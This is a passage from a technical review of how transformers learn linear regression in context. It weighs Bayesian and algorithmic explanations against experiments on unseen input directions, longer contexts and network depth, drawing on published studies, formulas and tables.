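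In that range, a Bayesian predictor and the plain rule "use the lower-dimensional fit whenever it is perfect" give the same answer. They can differ on shorter contexts. With d = 2 and the single example x = (1, 1), y = 1, the simpler component has a posterior probability of 0.52 and the posterior mean is (0.76, 0.24), while the plain rule gives (1, 0). If the label is 3, the probability falls to 0.13, because a label that large is more likely when both weights contribute. The posterior mean is then (1.69, 1.31), while the plain rule gives (3, 0). Deora and colleagues compared their networks with the two least-squares solutions but not with the posterior mean, so their result fits either description.

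## Inputs and weights from directions absent in training

A harsher test removes whole directions from the training distribution. In *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) randomly split a 20-dimensional space into a 10-dimensional subspace A and its orthogonal complement B. They trained some networks on prompts whose inputs all lay in A, and others on prompts whose weight vectors all lay in A. They tested the networks on A and on prompts that involve B. The architecture, the 40 noiseless examples per prompt and the 500,000 training steps follow Garg and colleagues.

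Hill and colleagues found similar failures under both restrictions and count them as the same evidence against least squares. For the Bayesian account, however, the two restrictions have different consequences. If all training weights lie in A, then under the training prior the labels do not depend on the inputs' components along B. The posterior formula becomes least squares on inputs projected onto A. If only the inputs lie in A, the prior on w still covers the whole space and the posterior formula is OLS. The predictions for noiseless labels are:

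| Restricted in training | Test prompts | Posterior formula of the training prior | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Weights in A | Exact from 10 examples | Exact from 20 |
| Weights | Weights in B | Never finds them | Exact from 20 |
| Inputs | Inputs in A | Exact from 10 | Exact from 10 |
| Inputs | Inputs in B | Exact from 10 | Exact from 10 |
| Inputs | Inputs in the whole space | Exact from 20 | Exact from 20 |

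(As before, the posterior formula is taken in the limit in which the label noise shrinks to zero.)

### Restricted weights

The networks trained on restricted weights did much worse when the test weights lay in B. When the test weights were a blend tP_A w + (1 − t)P_B w, where P_A and P_B are the projections onto the two subspaces, the error rose gradually as t fell. Both results rule out OLS, and the Bayesian account predicts both. For a predictor that ignores B, the part of the label that comes from B acts as noise with variance 10(1 − t)². With 40 examples, the expected error of least squares on inputs projected onto A is 13.4(1 − t)². At t = 0 this is 34% worse than always predicting zero, because the predictor fits weights in A to labels that don't depend on A. A measured error curve could be checked against this formula.

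The network's implied weight vectors also suggest that it mostly ignored B. Hill and colleagues found that the vectors' average length was 0.35 within A and 0.04 within B. Both lengths are puzzlingly small, since a weight vector from the training distribution has a typical length of about 3.1. The ratio between them, nearly nine to one, is therefore more informative than either length.

The clearest evidence comes from prompts inside the training distribution. Hill and colleagues also trained networks on weight subspaces of 5 and 15 dimensions, and each network's error levelled off once the number of examples reached the dimension of its subspace. OLS needs 20 examples whatever the subspace, and after five it still leaves 75% of the label variance unexplained. So, as the paper's title says, these networks did not learn least squares, but they did learn to use the training prior. Gradient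 descent preconditioned with the projection onto A would do the same, so the result does not show whether the networks use that procedure or a posterior formula.

All three networks failed on tasks with weights in all 20 dimensions. Under claim (b), that the network applies its training prior's posterior formula to every prompt, the error with 40 examples should be 86%, 67% and 41% of the label variance after training on 5, 10 and 15 dimensions, respectively.

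### One subspace or two

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, worked out the case of restricted weights for one layer of linear attention. They trained on weights from a single r-dimensional subspace and tested on a subspace tilted away from it by an angle θ. In the limit of long contexts, the error is

r sin²θ + σ².

The best layer projects the weights onto the training subspace, so it loses any part outside it. When the weights are at 90 degrees to that subspace, the layer does no better than always predicting zero. A six-layer GPT-2-style network, trained with d = 20, r = 5 and no label noise, gave the same errors once the context was long enough.

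A detail of the experiment complicates this apparent success for the Bayesian account. To keep the prior non-degenerate, Kwon and colleagues gave the weights an extra variance of 0.00001 in every direction. With noiseless labels and at least 20 examples, the exact posterior mean under that prior is the true weight vector, whichever way it points. Taken literally, claim (b) therefore predicts no error at any angle, but the network did make errors. It behaved as if the extra variance were zero. Training hardly penalises this, since ignoring the other 15 directions adds only 0.00015 to the error, compared with a label variance of 5.

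A second experiment makes it difficult to rescue the Bayesian account by saying that the network follows a slightly simplified prior. Each training task came from one of two orthogonal five-dimensional subspaces, and the test tasks lay at angles between them, where there were practically no training tasks. Given enough examples, the error was close to zero at every angle. Kwon and colleagues proved this for the linear layer and observed it in the GPT-2-style network.

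A Bayesian predictor that treats the tiny variance as zero would fail this test. It would pick the subspace that fits the examples better and discard the component along the other, which at 45 degrees leaves half of the label variance unexplained. So the exact prior explains only the second experiment, and the simplified prior explains only the first. A single Gaussian with the overall covariance of the training weights explains both, because it has variance throughout the span of the two subspaces and almost none outside. Gradient descent preconditioned with that covariance also explains both, and this is how the linear layer works.

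The network of Panwar and colleagues did use a mixture prior, so this result doesn't show that transformers cannot. Kwon and colleagues trained on prompts of 150 examples, where recognising the subspace brings little or no benefit because ten examples are enough without it. Shorter prompts from a training subspace would be more informative, because after seven noiseless examples the mixture posterior is exact while the single Gaussian still leaves 30% of the label variance unexplained.

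Kwon and colleagues suggest that models often appear to generalise beyond the training distribution simply because the test weights lie in the span of the training weights. Their follow-up, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026), extends the analysis to training subspaces that share some directions. Models again generalise throughout the span but not beyond it. The shared directions also shorten the long initial plateau in training, when the loss barely falls.

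Networks probably do not generalise to every direction in the span of their training data. A small cap of a sphere spans the whole space, but the networks trained on small caps did not generalise to the opposite side of the sphere.

### Restricted inputs

When the training inputs were restricted, no training prompt has a component along B, so claim (a), that the network is optimal on the training distribution, implies nothing about B. Predictions for B do follow from claim (b) and from every procedure that works on the raw inputs. OLS, gradient descent and Newton's iteration treat all directions alike, so a network that ran one of them should do as well on B as on A.

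The networks of Hill and colleagues had low errors on A, but much higher errors on B and on the whole space. Adding label noise during training did not prevent this failure. The failure counts equally against the posterior formula and the named procedures, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

A more forgiving version of the Bayesian account assumes a prior that sets the weights along B to zero. Inputs confined to A carry no information about those weights, so training cannot distinguish this prior from the experimenter's. Outside A, its posterior formula is OLS on inputs projected onto A. An algorithmic account could likewise assume that the network discards the inputs' components along B before it runs its procedure.

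Hill and colleagues tested this possibility with blended inputs tP_A x + (1 − t)P_B x. The network's error rose gradually as t fell but did not match the error of OLS on projected inputs, so the network neither uses the components along B correctly nor simply ignores them. Blending also shortens the inputs, and these networks are sensitive to scale. But the average squared length falls only from 10 to 5 at t = ½. Halving all inputs is a larger change, and it raised the error of Garg and colleagues' network to only 0.013.

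A likely cause is the network's first operation, a learned matrix that turns each 20-dimensional input into a 256-dimensional embedding. If all inputs lie in A, the training loss does not depend on how this matrix maps the directions in B. Components along B then enter the network as more or less arbitrary vectors, which later layers never learned to handle. (The curriculum may have loosened the restriction slightly. It sets some input coordinates to zero during the first 30,000 steps, and doing this to a vector in a randomly oriented subspace generally moves it out of the subspace.)

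This argument is exact for one layer of linear attention, whose prediction is xᵀU(1/n)Σyᵢxᵢ for some learned matrix U. When every training input lies in A, only the block of U that maps A to A affects the prediction. The other entries get zero gradient and keep their initial values. If the initial weights are small, the trained layer will predict almost zero for any prompt in B, although OLS would solve it.

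Outside A, the internal states of the larger networks also change. Hill and colleagues collected the network's final-layer vectors for each prompt and computed their main directions of variation. The two leading directions were almost the same across prompts in A, a pattern they call a spectral signature, but varied across prompts in B. A statistical test based on these two directions accepted 94% of prompts from A but only 19% of prompts from B. For a network trained on the whole space, the figures were 91% and 93%.

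The strength of this signature also correlates with the network's error, but the correlation is calculated across prompts from both A and B, so it may reflect little more than the difference between the two groups. The signature can flag unfamiliar prompts, but it does not show which computation fails on them.

### The gap to OLS on familiar prompts

Hill and colleagues report a gap between the network and OLS inside the training distribution too. The network, OLS and ridge regression had similar errors when there were fewer examples than dimensions, but with more examples than dimensions, the error of OLS was several orders of magnitude lower than that of the other two. Training the network two or three times as long made no appreciable difference. They conclude that transformers do not emulate least squares even on prompts from the training distribution.

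This is correct for exact least squares, but the ratio overstates the gap's importance. OLS has no error here apart from rounding, so any approximate predictor is worse by an enormous factor, even one as accurate as the comparable network of Garg and colleagues. The gap is equally strong evidence against an exact posterior formula, which is the same as OLS on these prompts. It does not rule out a procedure that stops early or multiplies imprecisely.

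### Familiar directions with unfamiliar variances

Garg and colleagues ran two milder tests on a network trained with equal variance in all 20 directions. In one, they drew the test inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace. This reverses the experiment of Hill and colleagues, because the training inputs covered every direction and the test inputs covered only some. The network succeeded, with errors of 0.036, 0.0014 and 0.00057 after 10, 20 and 40 examples.

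With between 10 and 20 examples, the inputs in this test are linearly dependent, which practically never happens in training with so few examples. The result therefore rules out a shortcut that works only for independent inputs. However, the test is easy in another respect, because an iterative procedure would converge faster than usual. With 40 examples, the largest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX is about 9 times the smallest, compared with more than 30 times on training prompts.

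The other test kept all 20 directions but gave them very unequal variances, proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on down to 1/400. After the inputs were rescaled to their usual average length, the strongest direction had a variance of 12.5 and the weakest 0.03. The network matched OLS for up to 10 examples, and then its error levelled off, although OLS becomes exact at 20. Neither OLS nor the posterior formula depends on the distribution of the inputs, so this plateau is evidence against both as descriptions of what the network computes.

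The weak directions are probably the cause. The ten weakest carry only 2.9% of the label variance, so a network can match OLS closely in short contexts without handling them well. A further test by Garg and colleagues suggests that the strong direction is not the cause. In that test, all the example inputs had the same pattern of signs, so one direction had a mean square of about 13 and the other nineteen had 0.36 each. The error after 40 examples was only 0.004.

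Plain gradient descent with step sizes suited to the training prompts would diverge along such a strong direction. An unfinished Newton iteration that takes its starting scale from the prompt would converge along the strong directions but not the weak ones, which is the pattern in the test with unequal variances. Larger networks usually had lower errors on these prompts, which fits the idea that they can complete more of the computation. But a network that had only learned an accurate approximation for typical prompts could also improve with size.

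### What theory proves for one layer

The formula in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* shows which shifts a single layer of linear attention tolerates. For training inputs with covariance Λ and test inputs with covariance Λ′, the prediction in the limit of long training and test contexts is

ŷ = xᵀΛ⁻¹Λ′w.

If the two covariances are equal, they cancel and the prediction is correct for any weight vector and any query, so changing the tasks or queries causes no error. If the covariances differ, adding examples to the prompt does not remove the error. For example, multiplying all inputs by c multiplies the prediction by an extra factor of c². On the unequal variances of Garg and colleagues, the layer would overestimate the coefficient along the highest-variance direction by a factor of 12.5. Their 12-layer network did far better than that, so it must adapt at least partly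 to the covariance of the inputs in the prompt.

Adjusting the attention temperature can correct for a change of scale. In the noiseless case, the optimal temperature that Demir and Doğan derived grows as c², which cancels the extra factor. But the temperature is a single number, so it cannot correct twenty directions that each need a different factor.

Training on varied covariances does not fix the single layer's errors either. Suppose the variance of each input coordinate in each prompt is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The trained layer still applies one fixed matrix to every prompt. In long contexts, it multiplies the coefficient along a coordinate with variance λ by λ/3, so the coefficient is on average a third of its correct value. A third of the label variance then remains as error, even on prompts from the training distribution. To remove this error, the layer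 would have to invert each prompt's covariance, which it cannot do.

GPT-2-style networks did better in the same paper's experiments. Those trained with equal variances handled random variances at the original scale but failed when all the variances were four or nine times as large. Training on random variances improved the results at the larger scales, though the networks still did worse than OLS at nine times the original variances. Hill and colleagues similarly found that training a network on inputs at one, two and three times the usual scale greatly reduced its errors at unfamiliar scales.

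## Contexts longer than those in training

In this test, an experimenter trains a network on prompts with at most N examples and tests it on prompts with M examples, where M is larger than N. Every input and label still comes from the training distribution, so only the number of examples is new. This largely avoids a problem with tests that use rescaled inputs or unseen directions. Those tests expose the network to values that training never produced, so a failure may show only that its arithmetic works over a limited range.

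### Three possible error curves

As the context grows, the error keeps falling for the posterior formula and for any procedure that converges to OLS. In 20 dimensions with σ² = τ² = 1, the expected error of OLS is 1/(n − 21) of the variance of the noiseless label, or 5.3% with 40 examples, 1.7% with 80 and 0.26% with 400. But with a fixed number of gradient steps, the error levels off or, if the steps follow the gradient of the summed error, eventually rises.

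The comparison needs noisy labels, because without noise the error of OLS is already zero after 20 examples.

Even with noise, the error curve may be of little use for studying a deep network. Twelve gradient steps of size 0.3 on the averaged error leave 0.7¹², or 1.4%, of each coefficient unrecovered in a very long context, so the error levels off at about 0.02% of the label variance. OLS needs more than 5,000 examples to reach that level. With a few hundred examples, the error curves for both methods are still falling.

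### The implied ridge penalty at each length

The implied ridge penalty can show the difference sooner. For each context length n, the experimenter draws many contexts with the training noise and recovers the network's implied weight vector from each. The implied penalty at length n is the λ whose ridge solutions lie closest to these vectors on average. The search should allow negative values of λ, because a predictor that overshoots the OLS solution has a negative penalty.

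As n grows, the implied penalty stays at σ²/τ² for the Bayes-optimal predictor and at zero for OLS, but rises for fixed gradient steps on the averaged error. In the twelve-step example, it is about 0.014n along a direction whose eigenvalue is n. With 400 examples it reaches 5.6, while the Bayes-optimal penalty is still 1. The penalty implied by gradient descent is larger along weaker directions, so fitting strong and weak directions separately would provide a further check.

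The experimenter should also report how closely the best ridge solutions match the network's implied weight vectors. If a network applies ridge regression with λ = 1 to 40 of the 400 examples and ignores the rest, it shrinks the coefficients by about 5% on average, as ridge regression on all 400 would with a penalty of roughly 20. But its implied weight vectors would scatter widely around the ridge solutions, because they contain the noise of a 40-example estimate. An experimenter who looked only at the penalty would suspect unfinished gradient descent instead.

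### The exact result for one layer

For one layer of linear attention, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett derive the error at every combination of training and test length in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. If Λ is again the input covariance and B = Λ + (tr Λ)I, the matrix Γ in the layer's prediction formula equals Λ + B/N. For noiseless labels, the expected squared error, averaged over tasks, then simplifies to

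tr(Γ⁻²Λ²B)/M + tr(Γ⁻²ΛB²)/N².

With standard Gaussian inputs, dividing by the label variance d gives

(N/(N + d + 1))² · (d + 1)/M + ((d + 1)/(N + d + 1))².

Only the first term depends on M. It comes from random variation in (1/M)Σxᵢxᵢᵀ, which averages out as examples accumulate. The second term comes from shrinkage. When contexts are short, this variation adds more error to larger predictions, so training lowers the loss by multiplying every prediction by N/(N + d + 1). That factor is part of the trained weights, so it stays the same in longer contexts, where it is no longer needed.

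For d = 20, the formula gives these errors as fractions of the label variance:

| Test examples M | Layer trained on 40 examples | Layer trained on M examples |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.344 | 0.344 |
| 80 | 0.231 | 0.208 |
| 400 | 0.141 | 0.050 |
| 4,000 | 0.121 | 0.005 |

The right-hand column shows that a single layer can make good use of 4,000 examples if it trains on that many. The floor of 0.119 in the middle column is therefore due to the training length. Training on 100 examples would lower the floor to 0.030. Adding noise to the test labels would not change the floor, because the extra error from the noise falls as 1/M.

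In long contexts, the layer's implied ridge penalty is M(d + 1)/N. After training on contexts of 40 examples, the penalty is about 210 at M = 400 and 2,100 at M = 4,000, while the Bayes-optimal penalty for noiseless labels is zero at every length. This formula holds if the layer divides its sum by the current number of examples. If it kept dividing by 40, its predictions at M = 400 would be about 6.6 times too large.

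### Experiments on full transformers

*Re-examining Learning Linear Functions in Context* (Naim, Fouillé and Asher, 2024) reports some of the clearest failures of transformers on linear functions, but it does not test contexts longer than those in training. Naim and colleagues trained more than 30 models on functions f(x) = ax + b. Training used 500,000 steps of 64 prompts and over 1.3 billion examples, or about 41 points per prompt, and the test prompts also had 41 points.

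What they changed was the scale of the coefficients. The errors below are for a 12-layer network that trained on coefficients with a standard deviation of 1:

| Standard deviation of the test coefficients | Network | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 199.3 |

Least squares needs only two points to find a line exactly. For f(x) = 30x + 30, the network's predictions never settled, even with more points in the prompt. Other networks were trained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5, which keep every label between −30 and 30. On f(x) = 9x, the largest network's predictions flattened out near 30 and −30. The study concludes that the networks do not perform linear regression and instead draw on similar sequences from training.

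Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trace the hard limit on predictions to the normalisation before the output layer. A network trained without this step had no hard limit, but its errors still rose steeply with the scale of the coefficients. This study also used 41 points per prompt in both training and testing. A pure length test keeps the labels within their usual range, so its outcome can't be predicted from either study.

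Zhang, Frei and Bartlett trained GPT-2-style networks on noiseless regression problems in 20 dimensions, with up to 40, 70 or 100 examples, and then tested them on longer prompts. In each case, the error spiked once the prompt exceeded the training length, whether the input covariance was fixed in training or varied between prompts.

Taken at face value, the spike contradicts both the posterior formula and OLS. It also seems inconsistent with an iterative algorithm that diverges because its steps use a sum that grows with each example. Such an algorithm would fail gradually, since the 41st example adds only about 2.5% to the average eigenvalue of XᵀX.

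Zhang and his co-authors suspect that the spike comes from the position embeddings, the learned vectors that encode each token's position in a GPT-2-style network. Training adjusts the vector for a position only if some prompt reaches that position, so the vectors for later positions keep their random initial values. The paper does not explain why the spike was smaller for inputs with higher variance. One possible reason is that a random position vector of fixed size matters less when added to a larger input.

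Panwar and colleagues tested this explanation more directly. They trained networks on prompts of up to 40 examples, again without noise and in 20 dimensions. With position encodings, the error grew beyond 40 examples. Networks without them did much better on longer prompts and almost as well on prompts within the training range. The same was true for sparse regression, in which only three of the 20 weights are non-zero.

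Most of the rise therefore seems to come from the position encodings, not from the rule the network learned. The rest does not favour either account, because with noiseless labels the posterior formula, OLS and a nearly converged iteration all predict a low, flat error curve beyond 40 examples. No published study appears to have measured a transformer's implied ridge penalty at lengths beyond those in training, which would distinguish a constant penalty from a growing one.

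### Other causes of failure at new lengths

Softmax attention can also fail in long prompts. In the format of Garg and colleagues, each input and its label occupy neighbouring tokens, so the network has to combine them. An attention head might do this by giving one token a much higher score than the others. Naim, Bolte and Asher show that if this score exceeds all the others by Δ, the token receives at least 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ)) of the attention among n tokens. When the other scores are all equal, the token receives exactly this share, which for Δ = 5 falls from 65% in a prompt of 81 tokens to 16% in one of 801. A head that averages over all the examples does not have this problem.

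Attention can also become too narrow. Naim, Bolte and Asher measure this with the effective context size, 1/Σaⱼ², where aⱼ is the attention weight on token j. It equals n when attention is uniform over n tokens and 1 when all attention goes to one token. When queries came from a range nine times as wide as in training, the average effective context size in the first layer fell to about 1.8. Recording it at each test length would help show whether a network uses the added examples.

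Work on other tasks gives little reason to expect in-context regression to extend easily to longer prompts. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) links success at new lengths to sparsity and locality, meaning that each output depends on few tokens, preferably nearby ones. A regression prediction instead depends on every example in the prompt.

Performance on contexts longer than those in training also depends on the training run. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, got transformers to add integers 2.5 times as long as those in training, but success varied widely with the random seed. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, found that language models can overfit to their training length. With weight decay, performance on longer texts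 peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. The decline came later without weight decay. These models used a position encoding chosen because it extrapolates well, so better encodings alone may not solve the problem.

Regression networks often train for 500,000 steps, so a test on longer contexts should cover several seeds and several stages of training. If networks that agree up to 40 examples disagree at 80, their behaviour at 80 is poor evidence about the rule they share at 40.

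### Controls

The simplest control is to remove the position encodings. *Length Extrapolation of Transformers* (2023), a survey, reports that transformers can succeed at new lengths on small synthetic tasks without them. But even without the encodings, networks like GPT-2 still receive some information about position, because each token can attend only to earlier ones.

Relative encodings, which depend on the distance between tokens, avoid untrained position vectors but can make distant examples count for less. ALiBi, a common type, lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The error may then level off with more examples, even if the network would otherwise weight all examples equally.

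Another option is to keep the position embeddings but start each training prompt at a random position in a much longer range. Training then adjusts every position's vector, even though no prompt has more than N examples. The distances between tokens remain short, however, so it would be even better to spread each prompt's tokens over the whole range, in their original order.

Training on a second task with long prompts could also expose the network to late positions. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), however, transformers trained on a short task and a related longer one could perform the short task at the longer length. If the second task resembles regression, it may therefore teach the network how to handle long regression prompts, and the test would no longer show what the network learned from short ones.

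An experimenter can also estimate the effect of length itself by adding pairs that should change the prediction very little. Each rival predicts a specific response when a prompt grows from 40 pairs to 80:

| Added pairs | Bayes-optimal predictor | OLS | Fixed steps on the averaged error | Fixed steps on the summed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 40 pairs again | Slightly less shrinkage | No change | No change | As if all eigenvalues doubled |
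| 40 pairs with zero input and zero label | No change | No change | As if all eigenvalues halved | No change |

None of these rules predicts a large change in both rows, so if a network's predictions change substantially in both, positions or attention are the more likely cause.

Repetition can also be tested within the training length, by comparing a prompt of ten distinct pairs with one that contains each of them four times. This multiplies XᵀX by four. Along a direction where the eigenvalue rises from 1 to 4, ridge regression with λ = 1 increases the fraction it keeps from 0.50 to 0.80. Fourteen gradient steps of size 0.05 on the summed error increase it from 0.51 to 0.96. On the averaged error, a fixed number of steps of fixed size leaves it unchanged.

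The last prediction holds only if the step sizes are the same at 10 and 40 pairs, and training on every length up to 40 does not guarantee that. Exact repeats are also very unusual under the training distribution, though repeats with new label noise for each copy are somewhat less unusual.

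## Depth, conditioning and speed of convergence

A transformer passes its prompt through a fixed number of layers. If those layers carry out the steps of an iterative procedure, predictions taken from successive layers should improve at the rate that procedure converges. On ill-conditioned contexts, where the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX is many times the smallest, the improvement should slow as much as the procedure does.

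The Bayesian account predicts neither pattern, because the posterior formula determines the final answer but not how a network reaches it. Tests of depth therefore mainly provide evidence about claim (c), that the network executes a named procedure. They can also separate procedures that converge to the same formula, such as gradient descent and Newton's iteration, and so can't be told apart by their final outputs.

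### The two rates at condition number 100

Suppose the eigenvalues of XᵀX range from 1 to 100. The best constant step size for gradient descent is η = 2/101, and each step multiplies the error along the weakest direction by 99/101. Gradient descent needs 346 steps to bring that error below 0.1% of the OLS coefficient. Newton's iteration with α = 1/100² starts with an error of 99.99% of the coefficient, but it squares this fraction at every step, so it needs only 17 steps.

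| Condition number | Remaining error | Gradient steps | Newton iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 35 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 69 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 346 | 17 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 691 | 18 |

When the condition number grows tenfold, gradient descent needs ten times as many steps, while Newton's iteration needs only seven more.

A network can learn a different step size for each layer, which speeds up gradient descent. With eigenvalues between 1 and 100, the best schedule takes 38 steps to reduce the error below 0.1% of its initial value. After 12 steps, up to 18% of the error can remain, so a 12-layer network that solves such contexts accurately is not taking one plain gradient step per layer.

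### Linear attention layers and gradient steps

Von Oswald and colleagues first trained a single layer of linear attention on noiseless regression. They compared it with their hand-built gradient step, whose step size they had tuned on 10,000 tasks. The two gave almost the same predictions and implied weight vectors.

Three further checks compared the trained layer with the gradient step. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones left the loss unchanged. The trained layer and the gradient step also lost accuracy together when the inputs or true weights exceeded their training range. When the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, damping each update by a factor of 0.75, the loss fell exactly as it did for repeated gradient steps. This last result is the most telling because training used the layer only once and so did not optimise it for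 repeated use.

Networks with multiple layers generally had a lower loss than the same number of plain gradient descent steps. This was true of a two-layer network that used the same weights twice and a five-layer network with separate weights. Early in training, both resembled plain gradient descent, but by the end they were much closer to GD++, the variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. In the five-layer network, averaging the trained and hand-built weights raised the loss, so the evidence for GD++ there depends on outputs and ten fitted parameters.

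GD++ converges much faster than plain gradient descent. Each layer transforms the inputs so that an eigenvalue s becomes s(1 − γs)². If the eigenvalues lie between 1 and 100, choosing a suitable γ at each layer cuts the condition number from 100 to about 17 after one layer, 3.6 after two and 1.3 after three. The number of layers needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the condition number, as it does for Newton's iteration.

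The number of layers also doesn't reliably indicate the number of gradient steps. When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and labels in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched only one gradient step. Its first layer seemed to copy each label next to its input, which left only the second layer for the regression. Networks with softmax attention and layer normalisation still agreed well with gradient descent, but less closely than those with linear attention.

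### From one layer to sixteen

Akyürek and colleagues trained standard transformers with 1 to 16 layers on noiseless problems, choosing the best width and number of heads at each depth. When the context had too few examples to determine w, the predictions of one-layer networks came closest to those of a single gradient step, those of networks with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those of networks with eight or more layers to OLS.

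The evidence for the first two algorithms in this apparent progression of three is weak. The one-layer networks did not closely match a gradient step in absolute terms. They received inputs and labels in separate tokens, so they may have lacked the extra layer that von Oswald and colleagues' network used to pair each input with its label.

The label "ridge regression" depends on which candidates were compared. The data had no noise, so the Bayes-optimal penalty was zero, and the networks with two to four layers shrank their estimates too much. An iterative algorithm stopped before convergence would also shrink them, but the comparison again included no Newton iteration and no gradient descent beyond a single step or pass. Ridge regression was the only candidate with moderate shrinkage. A simpler reading of all three results is that deeper networks recover weaker directions.

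The width of trained networks provides some evidence against the Sherman–Morrison construction, which needs a hidden size proportional to d² because it stores a d × d matrix in a token. Akyürek and colleagues found that networks came close to ridge regression once the hidden size reached about 16 in 8 dimensions and 32 in 16 dimensions. Fu and colleagues found that 12-layer networks with a hidden size of 32 could imitate OLS in 20 dimensions, where the matrix would have 400 entries. These networks must either spread the matrix over many tokens or do without it.

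Akyürek and colleagues also looked for intermediate results with probes, small networks trained to recover a given quantity from the hidden states. In a 16-layer network for four-dimensional problems, the probes could recover Xᵀy from about layer 7 and the OLS weights from about layer 12. The probes did significantly worse on a control network trained with one fixed weight vector, so they were not simply solving the regression themselves. But the order is consistent with almost every candidate algorithm, since gradient descent, Newton's iteration and the closed formula all use Xᵀy to compute w. Probing for a quantity that only one procedure uses, such as Newton's successive approximations to the inverse of XᵀX, would be more informative.

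### Matching layers to Newton iterations

Fu and colleagues studied the layers of a single network instead of comparing networks of different depths. They used the 12-layer set-up of Garg and colleagues. They froze the network and trained a new linear readout for each layer to predict the label from that layer's hidden state, because middle layers do not output predictions.

The predictions improved from layer to layer, but this doesn't happen in every network that learns the task. In a 10-layer LSTM, an older type of sequence model, a readout from the first layer predicted as well as the whole network.

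Fu and colleagues compared a layer with a procedure by calculating the cosine similarity between their prediction errors after one example, two examples and so on. They repeated this for every number of steps and kept the number with the highest average similarity. From layer 3 to layer 9, the best-matching number of Newton iterations rose by about three per layer. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, from about 50 at layer 6 to about 200 at layer 7 and several hundred at layer 8.

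They conclude that the network approximately implements some second-order method, one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. They do not single out Newton's iteration, because BFGS, which estimates the curvature from successive gradients, also advanced by a roughly constant number of steps per layer.

The weakness of this method is that it picks the number of steps after the result is known, as Fu and colleagues' comparison with conjugate gradient illustrates. Conjugate gradient computes its step sizes and directions from the prompt, and the number of steps it needs grows with the square root of the condition number. The table gives the best match for each layer, with the similarity in brackets.

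| Layer | Newton iterations | Conjugate gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (0.929) | 1 (0.937) |
| 4 | 5 (0.923) | 2 (0.923) |
| 5 | 8 (0.927) | 4 (0.930) |
| 6 | 10 (0.954) | 7 (0.957) |
| 7 | 14 (0.980) | about 15 (0.982) |

Conjugate gradient matches each of these layers at least as well as Newton's iteration. The argument against it is that the number of steps needed to match each layer roughly doubles from one layer to the next, while the number of Newton steps increases evenly. That argument assumes that every layer does the same amount of work, which nobody has shown.

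All these matches may reflect a single fact. After k Newton iterations, the eigenvalue threshold at which coefficients are about half recovered is proportional to 2^(−k/2), so three more iterations lower it by a factor of 2.8. For gradient descent, the threshold is inversely proportional to the number of steps, so lowering it by the same factor takes 2.8 times as many steps. For ridge regression, the threshold is the penalty λ. A network whose implied ridge penalty shrank by a factor of 2.8 at each layer would therefore appear to run about three Newton iterations per layer, whatever algorithm it used.

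Each readout can also multiply a layer's predictions by whatever constant lowers the error, which hides any mistake in overall scale. A readout shows only that a prediction is available at a layer, not that later layers use it. Agreement in the last layers is almost guaranteed, because the network and both procedures end near OLS.

Fu and colleagues prove that k + 8 layers are enough for k Newton iterations, but the network in their proof would not produce the pattern they measured. It computes the inverse first and uses the labels only in its last five layers, so a linear readout at the query in a middle layer would have no information about the labels. It would also fit only four iterations into 12 layers, whereas the last layers of the trained network matched about 21. The construction in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* uses two layers of linear attention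 for each additional iteration, instead of one.

### Ill-conditioned inputs

Conditioning is a better test because it should affect the candidates differently. Fu and colleagues repeated their experiment with inputs whose covariance had ten eigenvalues of 100 and ten of 1, in new random directions for every prompt. The network again performed like 21 steps of Newton's iteration, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge.

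This is good evidence against plain gradient descent, and also against preconditioning with a fixed matrix, since the weak directions change with every prompt. A learned schedule of step sizes would not be enough either, because with 40 examples the eigenvalues of XᵀX range from roughly 5 to 9,000, and no choice of 12 step sizes handles that range well. It would be enough in very long contexts, where two steps, one suited to each distinct eigenvalue, would solve the problem.

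The similarity scores alone do not distinguish Newton's method from gradient descent. At layer 6, the best Newton match was 13 iterations, with a similarity of 0.977, while about 700 gradient steps scored 0.978. The evidence against gradient descent is that six layers cannot plausibly carry out 700 gradient steps.

The test does not rule out GD++, because GD++ reduces the condition number at every layer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's iteration and converge at a second-order rate, a finding they credit to Vladymyrov and colleagues. Much of the apparent disagreement between "transformers do gradient descent" and "transformers do Newton's method" is therefore about names. Both groups found that networks with several layers converge faster than plain gradient descent.

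By the arithmetic above, Newton's iteration needs about 13 more steps to reach the same error when the condition number is 100 times larger. A network that matches 21 iterations on both kinds of input should therefore be less accurate on the ill-conditioned ones, by an amount that one can calculate in advance.

Fu and colleagues drew their training and test prompts from the same distribution, so the network may also have adapted to these particular eigenvalues during training. A stricter experiment would use the same network for well-conditioned and ill-conditioned contexts. The experimenter would estimate how many iterations each layer corresponds to on the well-conditioned contexts, then predict every layer's error on the ill-conditioned ones with no further fitting.

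Ordinary prompts already include a small version of this experiment, because XᵀX often has an eigenvalue close to zero when there are about 20 examples. Fu and colleagues found that the final layer's similarity to OLS dipped near this point, while its similarity to Newton's iteration with a limited number of steps did not. This is consistent with a network that has not fully converged along the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

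### Where more layers stop helping

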